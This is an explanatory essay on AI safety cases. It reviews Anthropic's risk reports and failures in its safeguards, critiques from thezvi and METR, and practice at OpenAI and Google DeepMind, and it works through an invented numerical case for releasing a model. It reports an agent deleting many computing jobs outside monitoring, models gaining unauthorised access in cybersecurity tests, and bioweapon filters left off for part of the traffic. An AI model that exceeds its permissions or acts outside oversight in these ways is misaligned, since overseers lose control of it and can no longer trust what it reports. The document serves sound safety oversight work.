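The report also disclosed several failures in Anthropic's safeguards. In the longest, classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing alerted the company.

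Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had. Apart from authorised testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, none of which showed concerning misuse. The company also argues that real help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. This makes serious harm unlikely, but the February report had relied on a safeguard that was missing from part of the traffic. In August Anthropic raised its February rating for that danger from "very low" to "low".

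An error like this can easily outweigh a safeguard's tested failure rate. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, and 1% of dangerous requests never reach it. The share that gets through is then

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 ≈ 2%

which is twice the rate that tests of the classifier would show. Making the classifier perfect would remove only half of the problem.

In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, outside the company's logging and monitoring. One of the agents working on the task deleted many computing jobs, which alerted people to the incident. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident.

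Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing transcripts for METR in August, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

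The wider search is reassuring, but its method was tested on only four known incidents, all of which it found. A method that finds only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the search could be missing roughly half of such incidents.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, in a test involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody had yet found it when Anthropic called that model's risk "very low" and METR took some comfort from the weeks without a major incident. METR's statement was accurate because the incident did not happen in public use, but the clean record was weaker evidence than it seemed because an incident had gone unnoticed.

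These disclosures also count in Anthropic's favour. It did not have to reveal most of them, and thezvi, a severe critic of the argument, ended up with a moderately better opinion of the company's situation. A safety case that lists embarrassing failures is more believable than one that lists none. The failures are still hard to reconcile with the claim that staff would probably notice serious misbehaviour in time.

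### Pathways that are not on the list

Labs' reports give much less attention to risks outside the pathways they analyze. Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and that for each of the eight pathways it has a strong case that the harm is unlikely or that staff would detect or contain it. METR similarly agreed in the pilot that low risk on all nine pathways indicated low risk overall.

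thezvi rejects this step, much as Collman and colleagues objected to policies that covered only known dangers. Success on the listed pathways would say something about other dangers if those pathways were like a test set that the company had not seen while designing its safeguards. In fact it designed many of the safeguards with these pathways in mind.

The list also leaves out harm a model causes by accident. thezvi's example is a series of failures at OpenAI that ended in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. thezvi considers most of the harm incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, so the chapter would not cover a disaster that a very capable model caused through carelessness.

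Two features of Anthropic's reports support the criticism. First, the August list omits one of the pilot's nine pathways, a model leaking secrets to harm its developer, which Anthropic had been least able to rule out. There may be a good reason for the omission, since this pathway was also the furthest from a catastrophe, but omitting it does not reduce its risk. Second, the incidents behind the higher rating were attacks on outside computer systems, and cyberattacks are neither one of the eight remaining pathways nor one of the report's main categories of risk.

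Anthropic could partly test its list by counting how many of a year's serious surprises fit one of the pathways written down beforehand. If most do, the list is probably a good guide to the risk. Otherwise, the risk outside the list is probably larger than the risk it covers, and more analysis of the eight pathways would do little to reduce the total.

The report also acknowledges that models' abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as the models grow, that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Each of these possibilities could make several claims fail at once, so they deserved more weight in the final rating than a move from "very low" to "low" suggests.

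### What the two ratings leave undefined

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said its new risk reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The misalignment chapter has a formula, but the company filled it in with terms like "very low" and "somewhat low" instead of numbers. These terms can't be multiplied, and thezvi found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium".

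People who work with these ratings have trouble distinguishing them. METR's review of the pilot calls the risk of sabotage "low" in its summary and "very low" later on. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again described Fable 5's risk as "very low". Three weeks after that, the company raised its overall rating to "low".

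Other institutions define such words as ranges of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. A 10% chance of catastrophe would exceed any limit that other industries use, but Anthropic's wording doesn't exclude it. The company surely means a much smaller probability. Still, one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another might take it to mean 1 in a million. Both could agree with the report but disagree about whether anyone should run the model.

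The ratings also don't specify a time span or a size of harm. "Contributes significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" could describe a small rise in the chance of extinction decades from now or a large rise in the chance of a smaller disaster next year. Even a rough statement would help, such as "we think the chance that these models contribute to a catastrophe killing a million people within ten years is below 1%, and most of us think it is below 0.1%". Anthropic's reviewers could then say whether they agreed, and Anthropic could say in its next report whether the figure had risen.

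### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In September 2026, OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases for training. They provide for written dissent and vetoes by individuals, but they treat safety cases as an aspiration, not yet a requirement. Training is a good stage for a safety case because a model can do harm inside a company before the company releases it.

Giving each reviewer a veto can make a bad decision much less likely. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of missing a serious flaw in a planned training run. The flawed run is approved half the time if two votes out of three are enough, but only one time in eight if any reviewer can block it. Individual vetoes also cause more false alarms, and they help less if reviewers share the same information and blind spots or fear the consequences of using a veto.

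Written dissent preserves information that a joint verdict, like a median forecast, can hide. Publishing the dissent and its reasons would let outsiders judge whether the majority had answered them. But when labs only aspire to write safety cases, dissenters may have no complete argument to dispute.

OpenAI otherwise presents its evidence mostly in system cards, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra. In November 2025 Google DeepMind published a separate report on how Gemini 3 Pro compared with the company's critical capability levels. Reports of this kind show whether a model reached a threshold. Anthropic's reports also estimate, however vaguely, the risk that remains when a model has not reached one.

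## A worked safety case with a probability above zero

A developer that wanted to replace "very low" with a figure could fit the main calculation on one page, as the case below shows. Its developer, model, figures and dates are all invented.

### The claim and the first estimate

The developer wants to release a new model, Model M, to the public. The catastrophe is an event that kills 1,000 or more people, and the pathway is that someone misuses the model and its help contributes to the event. Before anyone estimated the risk, a regulator set a threshold under which the release may add at most 2 in 100,000 per year to the probability of such an event, counting all pathways. The model is too capable for an inability argument, so the case depends on safeguards.

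| Input | Invented value | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misuse | 5 per year | Government intelligence, records of banned accounts |
| Share of attempts that obtain substantial help despite the safeguards | 2% | Red-team tests |
| Chance that such help causes a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | Expert judgement |

The modelled risk is the product of the three inputs:

5 × 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.00001

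or 1 in 100,000 per year, which is half the threshold.

By the rule of three, supporting even the 2% would require about 150 independent red-team attempts, all of which fail. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, count something as a misuse attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it. At two weeks each, 150 attempts would take one tester almost six years. They get more information from each tester by recording how many harmful requests the tester gets answered as the hours add up. They then estimate how many real attackers would give up before spending that long, which adds another uncertain input, the patience of attackers.

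### What argument failure does to the total

The author now adds the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose reviewers put this at 5% and think that, if it happened, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 per year. The total is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00006

or about 6 in 100,000 per year. That is three times the threshold, so the case fails. The table shows what happens when the author tries to repair it.

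| Version of the case (all figures invented) | Modelled risk per 100,000 | Chance of argument failure | Yearly risk if the argument fails | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Better safeguards | 0.5 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 |
| Second line of evidence | 1 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.99 |
| Same, with a higher risk after failure | 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 11 |
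| Same, with access restricted | 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |

Almost all of the total risk comes from argument failure. Most developers would probably start by improving the safeguards, but halving the modelled risk would barely lower the total, and reducing it to zero would still leave 5 in 100,000.

A second line of evidence lowers the total much more. Suppose an outside team gives volunteers a version of the model without safeguards and measures how far they get on harmless tasks that stand in for the pathway. Their results don't depend on the developer's red-team tests. If the outside team's argument is also wrong in one out of five cases where the developer's is wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. The total then drops to 1.99 in 100,000, just under the threshold.

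The author could call that a pass, but it would leave no room for risk from other pathways, and the margin is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. The pass also depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 1,000. If the safeguards failed completely and the other inputs were right, the risk would be 1 in 2,000. The figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore allows for a total failure of the safeguards and a twofold error elsewhere.

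A risk of 1 in 100 would require a bigger mistake, such as the experts underestimating the danger of the model's help by a factor of 20. That is hard to rule out, because they had no record of such catastrophes to check their estimate against. An error that got past both teams may also be unusually serious. At 1 in 100, the total is 11 in 100,000 and the case fails again.

### When nobody can defend the figure

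If the author can't show that the risk when the argument fails is much below 1 in 100, the developer can restrict use, gather more evidence or decline to release the model.

Restricting use is often the quickest option. Suppose the developer gives access only to organisations it has vetted, which cuts serious attempts from five a year to one every two years. The modelled risk falls to 1 in a million. The risk after argument failure falls tenfold too, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, because there are a tenth as many attempts. The total is

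0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000. This works better than stronger safeguards because it reduces the risk whether or not the argument is sound. It does so only if the vetting still works when the rest of the argument has failed. If attackers can easily borrow a customer's account, the author shouldn't count the second reduction.

More evidence helps only if it concerns the figure in doubt. Another hundred red-team attempts would teach the developer more about the safeguards but nothing about how dangerous the model's help is. The developer could instead try to reduce the chance that the argument fails to 0.1%, which would bring the total for public access back to about 2 in 100,000. But few reviewers could justify being 99.9% confident in an argument of this kind.

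If neither approach works, the developer should not release the model. The developer will be tempted to revisit the 1 in 100 estimate and decide that 1 in 1,000 was reasonable after all. A record of earlier drafts makes such a change harder to hide. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that keeps each validated version of a safety case, so that overseers can trace what changed. To reveal this kind of change, the registry would need to keep rejected versions too.

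### Recording doubts and dissent

Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, treats a documented search for defeaters as an essential part of the case. It also describes a "countercase", a safety case for the opposite conclusion. An opponent of the invented release would try to show that it adds more than 2 in 100,000 per year and would probably begin with the experts' 1 in 10,000.

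Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard card for recording each doubt. The card records the claim being doubted, how the doubt arose, the reasons for it and the assessors' expertise. It also includes the developer's response, any disagreement between reviewers, the remaining risk and what should prompt another review. Gohar and colleagues want authors to keep rejected doubts too, with the reasons for rejecting them, because a later reviewer may find that those reasons no longer hold.

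One example is a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that the sensors would back one another up. The card records the doubt that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify a shared error. The designers had a partial remedy, but it was not available on every aircraft, so the card lists the doubt as open. A developer who relies on several classifiers trained on the same data should record a similar doubt.

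Nobody has yet shown that the cards improve safety cases in practice, and a dishonest author could also fill them in. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out serious doubts or concentrate on minor ones to make a case look robust, so counting resolved doubts is a risky way to measure confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a disagreement about whether resolving a doubt should raise confidence or merely restore it. In the invented case, it is safer to assume that confidence is only restored, because the 5% stands for mistakes that nobody has found, and correcting a known mistake doesn't show how many others there are.

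Investigation will leave some doubts neither confirmed nor refuted. In the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, the claim affected by such a doubt counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Somebody has to assess the remaining risk and accept it, not just list the doubt. Feakins and colleagues would give that decision to an identified "risk owner".

The document needs a separate place for dissent, because a reviewer can reject the argument and still accept the conclusion. METR did this in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Recording only whether METR agreed would have omitted its doubts about that evidence, which were more useful than its agreement.

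A dissenter should also give the figure they would use instead and the resulting total, so readers can see whether the disagreement affects the decision. OpenAI's guidelines provide for written dissent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive staff feedback along with each risk report, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the feedback, so outsiders may never learn what staff objected to.

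### The final statement

The safety case for the restricted release could open with the following statement. Every figure and date in it is invented.

> From 1 February to 31 July 2027, giving vetted organisations access to Model M, compared with not releasing it, adds at most 1.1 in 100,000 per year to the probability that misuse of a model contributes to an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The limit for all pathways is 2 in 100,000 per year. The developer is 99% confident that the supporting argument is sound. If it is, the added risk is at most 1 in a million per year; if not, the added risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000 per year. The bound of 1.1 in 100,000 includes both possibilities. The argument assumes that people with access make at most one serious attempt every two years, that at most 2% of attempts obtain substantial help, that such help causes a catastrophe in at most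 1 in 10,000 cases, and that the safeguards and monitoring cover all traffic. The bound excludes theft of the model and harm that the model causes without a malicious user, which separate safety cases argue add at most 0.4 in 100,000 per year. One of the five reviewers dissents and thinks that the risk if the argument is unsound could be 1 in 200 per year, because the experts who estimated the harm relied on similar sources. The bound would then be 5.1 in 100,000, which is above the limit. The head of safety, who owns the residual risk, considers the outside team's tests a sufficient answer and accepts the risk. This case expires on 31 July 2027. It reopens immediately if the developer detects two serious attempts within twelve months, if more than 5% of red-team attempts succeed, if any traffic bypasses the safeguards or monitoring, if new evidence supports the dissent, or if the developer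 makes the model more capable or widens access. While the case is open, the developer will admit no new customers, and it will suspend access if it cannot show within one month that the risk is below the limit.

The dissent is the most awkward paragraph to publish, because the release would be unacceptable if the reviewer were right. But without the dissent, readers would not know that the decision depends on a judgement about the outside team's tests.

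A public version should also say whether it leaves out anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside four developers, states at the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### Expiry and reopening

The listed events let the developer react to changes it notices, and the expiry date protects against the rest. Existing rules cover part of this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice requires a full risk assessment before a release and another before a significant update. Google DeepMind's framework says its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this does not explain what would make an update necessary. Figures such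 as two attempts or 5% define that in advance.

The author should choose those figures by asking how often they would give a false alarm and how often they would miss a real problem. If serious attempts occur at random, on average once every two years, the chance of two or more in a given year is about 9%, so the case would reopen unnecessarily about once in eleven years. If the vetting has failed and attempts occur five times a year on average, the chance of seeing at least two in a year is 96% if the developer notices every attempt, and 71% if it notices only half.

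Attempts deserve the closest attention because doubling them would double the total to 2.2 in 100,000. Doubling the share that obtain help, from 2% to 4%, would raise the total only from 1.1 to 1.2 in 100,000. A success rate of 5% would still be a reason to reopen the case, because an estimate that far off casts doubt on the rest of the argument.

The developer also has to react in time. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, a red team keeps attacking the safeguards after release, and the developer forecasts the risk one month ahead because it may need that long to fix a problem. It then strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the risk crosses the threshold. The month is a placeholder, since the right period depends on the developer. In the invented case, a month with no working safeguards would add about 0.4 in 100,000 to the year's risk, which would keep the total under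 the limit even with the excluded pathways counted. Six months would add about 2.5 in 100,000, which is more than the whole limit. In a real case, Anthropic's classifiers were missing from some of its traffic for almost a year.

After the release, the developer should compare its predictions with what happens. For example, if a safety case estimates how often a model refuses harmful requests, Buhl and colleagues say the developer should track the actual rate. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies monitor released models inconsistently and rarely use a standard method.

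Lee and colleagues go further and link the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so new test results update the case. They also note that companies often build products on models that a supplier can change without notice. A company in this position should reopen its safety case whenever the supplier changes the model. Automatic updates to the case can keep the known inputs current, but they won't add a pathway that nobody has thought of, so people still need to reread the whole argument when it expires.

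### What a reviewer should check

Three faulty versions of the final statement show what to look for first.

| Faulty statement | How a reviewer can spot the fault |
|---|---|
| "Model M poses no risk of catastrophe." | Ask which tests support it and work out the failure rate they allow. Even 150 failed attacks are compatible with a 2% success rate. |
| "The risk from Model M is low." | Ask two of the authors, separately, what probability would make the risk "medium". If their answers differ widely, the word has no agreed meaning. |
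| "The risk from Model M is 1.00 in 100,000 per year." | Multiply the inputs. If they give exactly the published total, the author has added nothing for argument failure. |

Many practitioners would distrust the numbers in the invented case. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases, whom they recruited through their own contacts. The interviewees usually gained confidence in a case through peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists, and they preferred these to numerical methods. Their caution has some support, because when Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of numerical methods, they mostly failed or got implausible results.

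Those methods pass confidence figures up through a whole argument, often with several extra settings at each step. The invented case has five inputs, and a reviewer can change any of them by hand. The main reason to do so is to find the input that most affects the result, since that input deserves most of the review. Here it is the risk if the argument fails, which would be easy to overlook in a long document about safeguards.

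Reviewers should also check some of the raw data. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". For every objection the author concedes, reviewers should find the figure or conclusion that changed because of it. If nothing changed, the author should explain why. thezvi complains that Anthropic conceded versions of several objections in its August report without altering its conclusions.

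A review applies only to the version the reviewer read, so the invented statement should name the version its five reviewers saw. METR (2026) promised to review Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 again if differences between the public version and the one it had read affected its opinion.

Finally, a review can change a decision only if it is finished before the decision is made. Anthropic bars its formal outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and asks them to comment within 30 days. But it sends them the report around the time the board receives it, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's review. For the invented release, the five reviewers should finish before the head of safety accepts the risk. Otherwise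 the review could become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", an exercise that merely approves a decision already made.
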